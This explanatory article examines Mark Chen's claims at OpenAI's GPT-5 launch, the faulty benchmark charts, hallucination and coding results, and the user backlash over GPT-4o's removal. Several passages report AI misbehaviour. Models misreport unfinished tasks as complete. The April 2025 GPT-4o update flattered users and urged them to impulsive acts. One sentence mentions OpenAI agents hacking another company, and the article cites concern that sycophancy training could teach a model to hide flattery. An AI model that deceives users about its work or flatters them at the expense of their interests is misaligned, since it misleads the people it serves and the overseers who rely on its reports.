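# Mark Chen and the Launch of GPT-5: His Claims, the Backlash and His Later Account

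## Mark Chen's part in the GPT-5 launch

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, opened the technical part of the launch livestream and gave two long interviews that came out the same day. He said GPT-5 would bring "reasoning", until then a separate, slower mode of ChatGPT, to all users. He also called it the most reliable reasoning model OpenAI had shipped and the best coding model on the market. His colleagues supplied most of the figures behind those claims. They also made most of the apologies after viewers found errors in the livestream's charts and users protested against the loss of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's previous default model.

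Chen studied at MIT and worked at the trading firm Jane Street before joining OpenAI in 2018, according to the hosts of the online talk show TBPN in their launch-day broadcast, *OpenAI LIVE* (2025). He sets OpenAI's research priorities with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Much of that work is deciding which ideas get computing power. *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an episode of the Core Memory podcast, described a laboratory of 500 people and a list of 300 internal projects that Chen had to help rank. He was still in that role on 30 September 2026, when Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an interview in which he defended OpenAI's safety record after its agents hacked another AI company.

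Chen told the YouTube interviewer Matthew Berman, in *Mark Chen* (2025), that choosing when to release a model was "a little bit of an art". He said most of the informal checking was done by the post-training team, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data. Chen also tried out new models himself. His tests included a favourite mathematical puzzle about random number generators, physics simulations that had to look right on screen, and requests for comments on documents he was writing.

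### Fast models, slow models and the menu between them

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Chen described GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as the culmination of that approach. A reasoning model is trained further to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results to convince him this could work at scale came in mid-2023. The extra steps tend to improve answers to hard questions, but they make the user wait longer.

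By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT offered both fast chat models and slower reasoning models. The default was GPT-4o, which was fast and popular with many users for its warm tone. OpenAI's main reasoning model was o3. Users could switch models through a menu called the "model picker", but the names were little help in choosing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 for signed-in users. One TBPN host told Chen that for many tasks he now kept two browser tabs open and sent one query to GPT-4o and another to o3 Pro.

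The name GPT-5 raised expectations because earlier whole numbers had marked large steps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TBPN on launch day that GPT-3 had been barely good enough for people to want to use it, while GPT-4 had "true real-world utility". Sam Altman, the chief executive, had added to the suspense the night before by posting a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying station in *Star Wars*, and TBPN's hosts could not agree on what he meant. Chen said OpenAI had required the new model to outdo GPT-4.5 on many of the qualities the company cared about. He thought it had done so even in creative writing, and said this was why OpenAI felt confident about the name.

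### The livestream of 7 August 2025

Chen hosted most of the first half hour but spoke for only a little over three minutes of the roughly 75-minute programme, according to the time stamps in The Sun's *LIVE* (2025), a recording of the stream with a transcript. Machine-made transcripts of that day's broadcasts sometimes attribute words to the wrong speaker. The TBPN transcript, for example, attributes a host's story about measuring a desk to Chen. The speaker is usually clear from context.

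Altman opened by promising users a team of "PhD-level experts in your pocket", then introduced Chen. Chen said people had previously had to choose between the quick responses of standard GPT models and the slower, more thoughtful ones of reasoning models, and that GPT-5 "eliminates this choice". He added that the aim was for the model to spend "just the perfect amount" of thought on each answer. Chen stated outright that the choice was gone, but described the perfect amount of thinking as an aim.

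His other claims were broad, and he gave no numbers for them. He called GPT-5 the most powerful, smartest, fastest, most reliable and most robust reasoning model "that we've shipped to date", which compared it only with OpenAI's own earlier products. His claim about coding also covered competitors' models: "We believe that GPT-5 is the best coding model on the market today." He added that GPT-5 would help whenever a user needed deep reasoning or expert knowledge, in fields such as mathematics, physics and law, and that free users would get it too.

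Chen then handed over to Max Schwarzer, who led post-training. Schwarzer went through the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and made the main claim about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. He called GPT-5 "by far our most reliable, most factual model ever". Rennie Song, an engineer, explained which models each group of users would get. Free users would be switched to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, once they reached a limit, while subscribers on the most expensive plan would also get GPT-5 Pro, the version that reasons longest.

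In the demonstrations that followed, Elaine Ya Le showed Chen's central claim in practice with two requests. She asked for a quick refresher on the Bernoulli effect, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, and GPT-5 answered at once. When she asked for a moving illustration of the effect, it reasoned first and then wrote nearly 400 lines of code in about two minutes. She told viewers that they no longer needed to remember to switch reasoning on. She also told them how to force it, within ten minutes of their hearing that the choice was gone. Anyone could type "think hard about this", and paying users could select the thinking model from the picker.

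A colleague whom the transcript calls both Tina and Christina announced that OpenAI would retire all its previous models. She had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a eulogy for them, and preferred GPT-5's. Yann Dubois closed this part by having GPT-5 build a web application for learning French. He ran the same request in several tabs because the results varied, and picked the ones he liked.

Chen came back to introduce ChatGPT's voice feature and its new personal settings. The presenter the transcript calls "Rochen" was Wang Ruochen, who had led the voice feature's development, according to *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Wang and Christina Kaplan showed adjustable speech, a choice of personalities and a link to Gmail and Google Calendar.

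Saachi Jain, who led safety training, made the safety claims. She said that GPT-5 was significantly less deceptive than o3 and the smaller o4-mini. By deception she meant a model misreporting what it did or whether it finished a task, which is most likely when the task is impossible or vague, or when the model lacks the tools it needs. She then introduced "safe completions", a new method of safety training, using the example of a question about how to ignite a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 had answered in full when the question was worded in neutral technical language, but refused when the same question came with a more explicit purpose. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to weigh the safety of its own answer. It may answer in part or in general terms, and when it refuses, it should explain why and offer a safer alternative.

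Sébastien Bubeck spoke next, about synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. His team had used o3 to write a curriculum for GPT-5 on complex topics. Bubeck called this a breakthrough and the beginnings of a "recursive self-improvement loop", in which each generation of models helps to train the next. Chen was more guarded when Berman asked him about the same work. He said that synthetic data could improve a model in meaningful ways, but that the research was still under way and had shown enough "signs of life" for OpenAI to use some of it in GPT-5. He would not say how much of the training data was synthetic.

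Chen's last task was to introduce a segment on health. The transcript labels its presenter only "Sam", almost certainly Altman, since the same person ended the conversation and handed over to Brockman. The guests were an OpenAI employee and his wife, who had used ChatGPT to understand her cancer diagnoses.

Brockman ran the rest of the programme, which he aimed at developers and businesses. Michelle Pokrass presented the coding scores and the version for programmers, and Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding-tool company Cursor, tried GPT-5 on a real software bug. Brockman made his own coding claim, calling GPT-5 the best coding model in the world. Pachocki spoke last and was more restrained than the earlier speakers. He said that much of what people would see in GPT-5 was "really just early glimpses of new ideas".

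### One product, several models

On stage, Chen described GPT-5 as a single thing that judged how long to think, while OpenAI's launch post described "a unified system" with several parts. A fast, efficient model answered most questions, and a deeper model, GPT-5 thinking, answered the harder ones. A router chose between them for each message based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction from the user.

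OpenAI planned to keep training the router on usage data, including when users switched models by hand, how often people preferred one response to another, and how often answers were correct, where it could measure this. A manual switch suggested that the router had chosen badly. Once a user reached the usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. Four models could therefore answer under the name GPT-5 in ordinary use, and GPT-5 Pro was a fifth. OpenAI said that it intended to merge these abilities into a single model "in the near future".

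Chen's descriptions that day left it unclear whether GPT-5 was one model or several. He told Berman that it was one of OpenAI's first models to combine pre-training and reasoning, which sounds like one model. A few minutes later he spoke of combining the two in "one surface", which fits the launch post better. He told TBPN that GPT-5 was a "one-stop shop, reasoning and non-reasoning". One of the hosts then asked him how many models GPT-5 mixed together and whether he could sketch its architecture. Chen replied with OpenAI's long-term hope for groups of specialised agents that would work together like a company, and did not mention the router. Someone who heard only Chen could reasonably have concluded that GPT-5 was one network that adjusted its own effort.

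A single model can give a hard question too little thought, but a router can also send the question to a weaker model, and the user then sees a poor answer under GPT-5's name. This happened on launch day, when the router broke down. Paying users could still choose GPT-5 thinking, and programmers could choose among three model sizes and set the reasoning effort, to which OpenAI had just added a "minimal" level. GPT-5 removed the need to choose, mainly for people who had never opened the menu, so the claim that it "eliminates this choice" was overstated.

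### Why Chen wanted the choice gone

Chen told TBPN that OpenAI had known "for the longest time" that o3 gave better answers than GPT-4o across the board, but that it was too slow and people often did not want to wait. The model menu added to the problem. The day before, Chen had spoken with someone who had always used GPT-4o and thought it was OpenAI's most advanced model. When Chen asked whether they had tried o3, the person asked why they would, when "three is less than four". The numbers belonged to separate series, but a newcomer could not have learned this from the menu.

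Chen also wanted everyone to have access to reasoning because he said it would make small hints in requests unnecessary. Users of older models had learned to add these hints, such as asking an image generator for five fingers and not six. A reasoning model, he said, can check and correct its own output. He described all this as part of a larger plan to move people towards "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks for their users as well as answering questions.

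The argument is persuasive for the person in Chen's story, who was missing better answers because of a misleading label. But it depends on the assumption that people stayed with GPT-4o because they did not know other models were better. Some had tried the alternatives and liked GPT-4o's manner, or wanted a particular model for a particular job. Shortly before Chen joined the TBPN broadcast, one host welcomed the end of the model picker but added that "a lot of people are going to be upset about that", and his colleague was already sorry to lose GPT-4.5.

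Chen conceded to Berman that combining the two kinds of model might sound like an obvious step. But he said OpenAI had developed pre-training and reasoning somewhat independently, and Schwarzer's team first had to make the reasoning models much faster, more robust and more reliable. OpenAI's own tests support him on speed. GPT-5 with thinking did better than o3 on several kinds of task while producing 50 to 80 per cent fewer tokens, the fragments of words in which a model writes, and fewer tokens generally mean a shorter wait. Reasoning was still too slow to replace GPT-4o's successor, so OpenAI kept that separate, faster model for most questions.

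## The claims about accuracy and coding, and the faulty charts

In his claim about reliability, Chen compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Schwarzer's claim that GPT-5 was "by far" the most factual was broader, because it also covered the fast models. The evidence for these claims, and for those about deception and coding, is in the launch post and a companion post for programmers, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

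### How often GPT-5 got facts wrong

OpenAI took its headline figures from typical ChatGPT prompts, anonymised and run with web search switched on. It reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45 per cent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and that when GPT-5 reasoned first, its answers were about 80 per cent less likely to contain one than o3's. Both figures are relative, so an 80 per cent cut could mean a fall in the error rate from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, or from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

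A second set of tests used LongFact and FActScore, two public collections of open-ended questions that call for long factual answers. Here OpenAI turned web search off and ran the reasoning models at high effort. Another language model, which could browse the web, then checked the answers, and OpenAI counted the share of individual claims that were false. The developer post gives these rates for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering:

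| Share of claims that were false, without web search | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| FActScore | 2.8% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

These numbers support Chen's claim. GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3 on all three tests, and it also beat o4-mini, which got 38.7 per cent of its claims wrong on FActScore. Schwarzer's "by far" is harder to defend, because GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on both parts of LongFact. The table also shows that o3 was a poor baseline, since it made at least three times as many false claims as GPT-4.1 on every test. Much of GPT-5's improvement over o3 therefore seems to come from fixing a weakness in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

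A model can also make fewer errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates this with results from the GPT-5 system card, the technical document released with the model. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly, got 26 per cent wrong and declined to answer 52 per cent. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly, got 75 per cent wrong and declined 1 per cent. OpenAI argued that most rankings reward guessing because they count only correct answers. For a user who cannot check an answer, "I don't know" is better than an invention, but it falls well short of what the "PhD-level experts" Altman had promised would provide.

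GPT-5 did less well in an outside test. *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a news report carried by Human Progress, describes how a researcher named Asai had GPT-5 cite scientific literature without internet access. It invented or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39 per cent wrong. A citation has to be right in every detail, so this is a harsher test than LongFact, where OpenAI had found about one false claim in a hundred. GPT-5 improved on earlier models in both tests, but the difference between its error rates shows that a single "hallucination rate" is a poor guide to tasks OpenAI did not measure.

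Users found simpler mistakes within a day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, the data scientist Colin Fraser posted screenshots of GPT-5 wrongly judging whether 8.888 recurring equals 9, and another user showed it failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79. The router was broken for part of that day, so some of these questions may have gone to the fast model when they needed the reasoning model. Screenshots of failures cannot establish an error rate, but these show that on the first day some users did not get the reliability OpenAI had measured in its reasoning model.

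### How often it misreported its own work

Jain had claimed that GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI traced the deception to the way it trains reasoning models. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks may teach it to report unfinished tasks as complete or to express too much confidence in an answer.

To measure this, OpenAI gave models tasks they could not do. One test used CharXiv, a set of questions about images, with the images removed. The older model, o3, still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. On impossible coding tasks, o3 was deceptive in 47.4 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 16.5 per cent, although OpenAI gave a different number for GPT-5 in the livestream.

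The difference was smaller in ordinary use. On a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found deception in 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's reasoning responses, a drop of 56 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent in the test with missing images. This supports Jain's claim, but roughly one reasoning response in 48 still misled the user about what the model had done or knew. OpenAI said "more work remains to be done".

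### The coding scores

The launch's main coding figure came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and gets credit only if the change it writes passes all of the hidden tests. GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent and o3 69.1 per cent. GPT-5 also used 22 per cent fewer output tokens and 45 per cent fewer tool calls than o3 at high reasoning effort.

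OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their known solutions did not reliably pass on its own computers, so the score covers 477. It also gave GPT-5 a short instruction to verify its solutions thoroughly. According to OpenAI, the same instruction did not help o3.

On Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, GPT-5 scored 88 per cent and o3 scored 79.6 per cent. OpenAI called this a one-third reduction in errors, but by the scores in its own table the error rate fell by about two fifths, from 20.4 per cent to 12 per cent. Its testers also preferred GPT-5's web pages to o3's in 70 per cent of comparisons.

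GPT-5's results against o3 were more mixed on τ²-bench, which tests whether a model can use software tools to solve a customer's problem. OpenAI publicised the telecoms version, on which GPT-5 scored 96.7 per cent and o3 58.2. On the retail version the two were almost level, at 81.1 and 80.2 per cent, and on the airline version o3 was ahead, at 64.8 per cent to GPT-5's 62.6. OpenAI published all three results in the developer post, but Michelle Pokrass mentioned only the telecoms result on stage.

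OpenAI ran its reasoning models at high effort for these comparisons, a setting it described as the upper bound of what someone using ChatGPT might experience. Someone whose question went to the fast model therefore had no reason to expect the same results.

### What went wrong with the charts

The SWE-bench scores first appeared on screen in a bar chart that had correct labels but drew o3's bar far too short. The labels gave 74.9 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning, 52.8 per cent for GPT-5 without it, 69.1 per cent for o3 and 30.8 per cent for GPT-4o. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that o3's bar was the same height as GPT-4o's. According to Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, the bar for GPT-5 without reasoning was nearly twice as high as o3's, despite its lower score.

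The chart showed o3's bar at the same height as GPT-4o's. If GPT-5's bar, for 74.9 per cent, were 10 centimetres tall, o3's should have been 9.2 centimetres and GPT-4o's 4.1. Assuming the other bars were to scale, GPT-5 looked about 2.4 times as good as o3, though its score was only 8 per cent higher. Every mismatch that critics listed involves o3's bar, so one wrong height would be enough to explain them all.

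The chart about deception had the reverse fault, with correct bars but a wrong label. For the impossible coding tasks, it labelled GPT-5's deception rate as 50 per cent and o3's as 47.4 per cent, which contradicted what Jain was telling viewers. Yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reported that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's label to 16.5 per cent, which fits the bars because 47.4 is nearly three times 16.5. The same slide showed the results for the missing images correctly.

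The first mistake exaggerated GPT-5's lead over o3, but the second made GPT-5 look worse by giving it a deception rate about three times too high. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* wrongly described the charts as making GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was.

FlowingData found the charts at 5:00 and 30:30 in the video. In the transcript of *LIVE*, those times fall within Schwarzer's talk on benchmarks and Jain's on safety. Pokrass later correctly read aloud the SWE-bench scores for GPT-5 and o3.

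Altman called the episode a "mega chart screwup" on X, and OpenAI's official account apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". On Reddit, Altman said that one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars and that another had wrong numbers, which matches the corrections. He said staff had been working late and were very tired, and that "human error got in the way". Chen is not known to have commented on the charts.

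WIRED wrote that GPT-5 had made the charts. PC Gamer jokingly raised the same suspicion but thought incompetence was the more likely cause. FlowingData noted that OpenAI had not said whether it used ChatGPT to make them. Nothing OpenAI has said, including Altman's explanation, suggests that GPT-5 made the charts. His explanation does not entirely rule it out, since tired people can fail to check a chart that software has made.

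Accounts also differ on whether the errors went beyond the video. VentureBeat reported that Altman said the launch post and the system card were accurate. Tech.co wrote that OpenAI had edited the post to correct its charts. PC Gamer found updated charts on OpenAI's website, with an added note about the 477 tasks, and the original video still on YouTube.

### "The best coding model on the market"

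The corrected chart showed that GPT-5 beat o3, but Chen had claimed that it beat all its competitors. Claude Opus 4.1, the obvious rival, from the AI company Anthropic, had scored 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 0.4 percentage points below GPT-5. The note about 477 tasks made some observers, including Elon Musk, wonder whether OpenAI had gained that lead by leaving out problems that GPT-5 did badly on.

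They asked because the missing tasks could have put GPT-5's score below 74.5 per cent. A score of 74.9 per cent on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored about 71 per cent on the full 500, and if it had solved them all, about 76 per cent. It needed to solve 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of 74.5 per cent.

There is a fairly innocent explanation for the missing tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent research group's guide to the benchmark, describes leaving out tasks that will not run properly as a common practice. Anthropic had used 489 tasks for an earlier Claude model, though its later releases used all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs, and calculated that doing so would change GPT-5 mini's score on one leaderboard by only 0.1 points. OpenAI also published the names of its 23 missing tasks, which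 makes cheating seem less likely. Still, a lead of 0.4 points is too small to settle which model was better, especially when each company ran the test in its own way.

Other evidence from that August is mixed. OpenAI's developer post quoted praise from companies that had tried GPT-5 early, though OpenAI chose which ones to quote. Cursor's Michael Truell called it the smartest coding model his team had used, and the coding-tool company Windsurf reported that it made half as many tool-calling errors as other leading models. VentureBeat found programmers posting examples in which Claude Opus 4.1 did better than GPT-5 at completing a task from a single prompt, but these programmers were dissatisfied and had also chosen their examples.

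*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that GPT-5 led a broader comparison, the Intelligence Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks. Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, and o3 came next.

Grok 4 outscored GPT-5 on both versions of ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, by 66.7 per cent to 65.7 on the first and 16 per cent to 9.9 on the harder second. These results would undercut a claim that GPT-5 was the best reasoning model in the world, but Chen had compared its reasoning only with OpenAI's earlier models. The puzzles also do not test programming. On coding, he could fairly have said that GPT-5 was level with the best. The public evidence could not establish his stronger claim, so "we believe" was a sensible hedge.

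### Later results

GPT-5's lead on SWE-bench Verified was short-lived. The programmer Simon Willison recorded scores of 76.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 77.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.9 per cent for OpenAI's own GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all released before the end of 2025.

OpenAI then abandoned the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, described an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82. Some hidden tests required details that the model had no way of knowing. In one case, a correct solution failed unless it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. Other tests checked for fixes to problems that the description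 had not mentioned.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, because the projects are public. It had GPT-5 prompt three newer models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions, in some cases word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

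OpenAI did not question GPT-5 itself in this way, so the finding does not prove that its score of 74.9 per cent was inflated. The faulty tasks matter more for the comparison with Claude. They make up about 16 per cent of the full test, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent, however well it programmed. Both models scored within ten points of that limit, so the 0.4-point difference between them meant very little.

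Hallucination has also proved hard to reduce to one number. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that penalises models for guessing when they do not know the answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. By that method, the SimpleQA results above would give the small GPT-5 model a rate of 33 per cent and o4-mini 99 per cent.

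In September, more than a year after Schwarzer's claim, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, still guessed 51 per cent of the time when it did not know the answer to an AA-Omniscience question, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor in November, answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but that score does not measure how often a model guesses.

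OpenAI has also revised figures from a later launch. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post. On the afternoon of the release, the model's listed hallucination rate changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2 per cent to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent "our best estimate of available model performance".

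## Sycophancy, GPT-4o and the users' revolt

Tests of accuracy and coding do not measure how a model behaves toward users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic, but many users were asking for GPT-4o back almost as soon as GPT-5 came out.

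### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

Chen explained the cause five weeks before the launch, on an episode of OpenAI's podcast, *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). He said OpenAI trains its models to answer in ways that would "elicit more thumbs up", and that signals like that, "if balanced incorrectly", can make a model more sycophantic. Users might enjoy hearing good things about themselves, but he did not think this was good in the long term.

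OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines many signals in training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them by several measures, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how much each measure counts.

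In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality makes up 80 per cent of the reward and approval the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training will push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

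OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On the podcast, Chen said that a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem and that OpenAI had picked it up "fairly early". That is a fair description of the days after the release, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with those users over the testers, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Such trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things,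 so they had the same weakness as the new training signal.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account written just after the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On the podcast with Chen, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, similarly said that OpenAI did not try to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT, but did care whether they were still coming back three months later, which he took as a sign of value. It is harder to bring people back after three months by flattering them than to get a thumbs-up that way, but people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back.

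### Daily users as a "byproduct"

Chen returned to the subject on launch day, when one of TBPN's hosts asked what OpenAI could learn from its users' behaviour. He said in *OpenAI LIVE* that there was "a lot of danger" in following the number of daily active users too closely. He gave the example of a user who describes a quarrel in which most people would think the user was in the wrong. A sycophantic model tells the user that they are right and that the other person is "gaslighting" them.

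Chen argued that OpenAI should instead be "opinionated" and build things that people would want in the future, even if they did not know it yet. The number of daily users would then be a "byproduct", a way to check that the company was on the right track. He did not want ChatGPT to turn into "engagement bait" over the next three or four years.

This is a sensible lesson to draw from April, since a company with a usage target can meet it by flattering people. But if the company trusts its own idea of what users will want, it also has less reason to ask them before taking away what they have. Chen also told TBPN that it was "not an accident that the models sound a certain way", because each company shapes its model's default tone, so GPT-5's manner was at least partly a choice. In its launch post, OpenAI described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and less given to unnecessary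 emojis.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the model directly against flattery, scoring its responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a sycophantic response, GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, about 64 and 72 per cent lower than GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, the fast model was sycophantic 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less often for paying ones.

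OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn in April, so it did not choose an easy baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that training against flattery could teach a model to hide it from users. He thought this would be more dangerous in the long run, although he counted subtler flattery as a large improvement for the time being. The figures also leave out emotional dependency, which OpenAI said was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare.

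The launch post included a warning that went largely unheeded: reducing sycophancy can also reduce users' satisfaction.

### From the eulogy to the return of GPT-4o

The livestream treated the end of the old models lightly. Tina Kim presented the two eulogies, judging by the list of speakers in *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum. She called one of GPT-4o's lines "rather generic" and said that GPT-5 was more like a "high IQ and EQ friend". A TBPN host read out a viewer's post that day comparing the event to "a funeral hosted by minimalists".

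Kim gave no date for the removal. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quoted release notes that listed eight models for retirement. The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Programmers could still use the old models, including GPT-4o, through OpenAI's API, the interface for building them into other software.

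Complaints filled Reddit almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a post with 10,000 votes that called the switch a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped the poster through anxiety and depression. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that another user wrote of losing "my only friend overnight". People found GPT-5 colder and more clipped, like an "overworked secretary". Others had lost a way of working, or suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. Subscribers also complained about message limits, and Altman put a promise to double them first in his reply.

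*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's main Reddit forum, found that 12.2 per cent of posts from 7 to 14 August expressed frustration with a version of the product, 11.3 per cent objected to GPT-4o's removal or the loss of control, and 7.6 per cent concerned missing conversations. Allowing for overlap, 1,332 posts, or 27.2 per cent, contained at least one of these complaints. About 30 per cent of those also involved emotional uses of ChatGPT, such as therapy or companionship.

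Altman responded on Friday 8 August, on X and in a question session on Reddit. In the X post, reproduced in Willison (2025), he said the "autoswitcher", OpenAI's router, had been down for "a chunk of the day" on Thursday, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose between models, show users which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. The fault probably gave many users a worse first impression of GPT-5's intelligence than it deserved. It does not explain why people missed GPT-4o's manner, which OpenAI had deliberately changed in GPT-5.

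Less than 26 hours after the livestream began, Altman wrote on Reddit "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan. On 12 August he announced that it was back in the menu for all paying users, along with a setting to show more models, including o3. GPT-4.5 was available only on the most expensive plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Paying users could also send up to 3,000 messages a week to the reasoning model. Chen had wanted to get rid of the menu, but within five days of the launch it had grown longer again. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

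The apologies also came from Altman. He wrote on X that suddenly removing models that users depended on for their work had been "a mistake". He went further at a dinner he hosted for reporters in San Francisco on 14 August. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up", while Roytburg, citing The Verge, has "totally screwed up some things". The restaurant was loud, and Platformer's reporter relied partly on handwritten notes. Altman said OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model. Asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, he replied, "I had not an ounce of that."

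On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that complaints about the model's earlier removal had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then, users could choose a "Friendly" style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth.

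GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the same day as the original GPT-5 Instant and Thinking models. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and OpenAI announced the retirement on 29 January, 15 days ahead. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and it remained in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

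OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say how many people that was, but with hundreds of millions of users, it could be several hundred thousand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher.

### Attachment, quality or lack of notice

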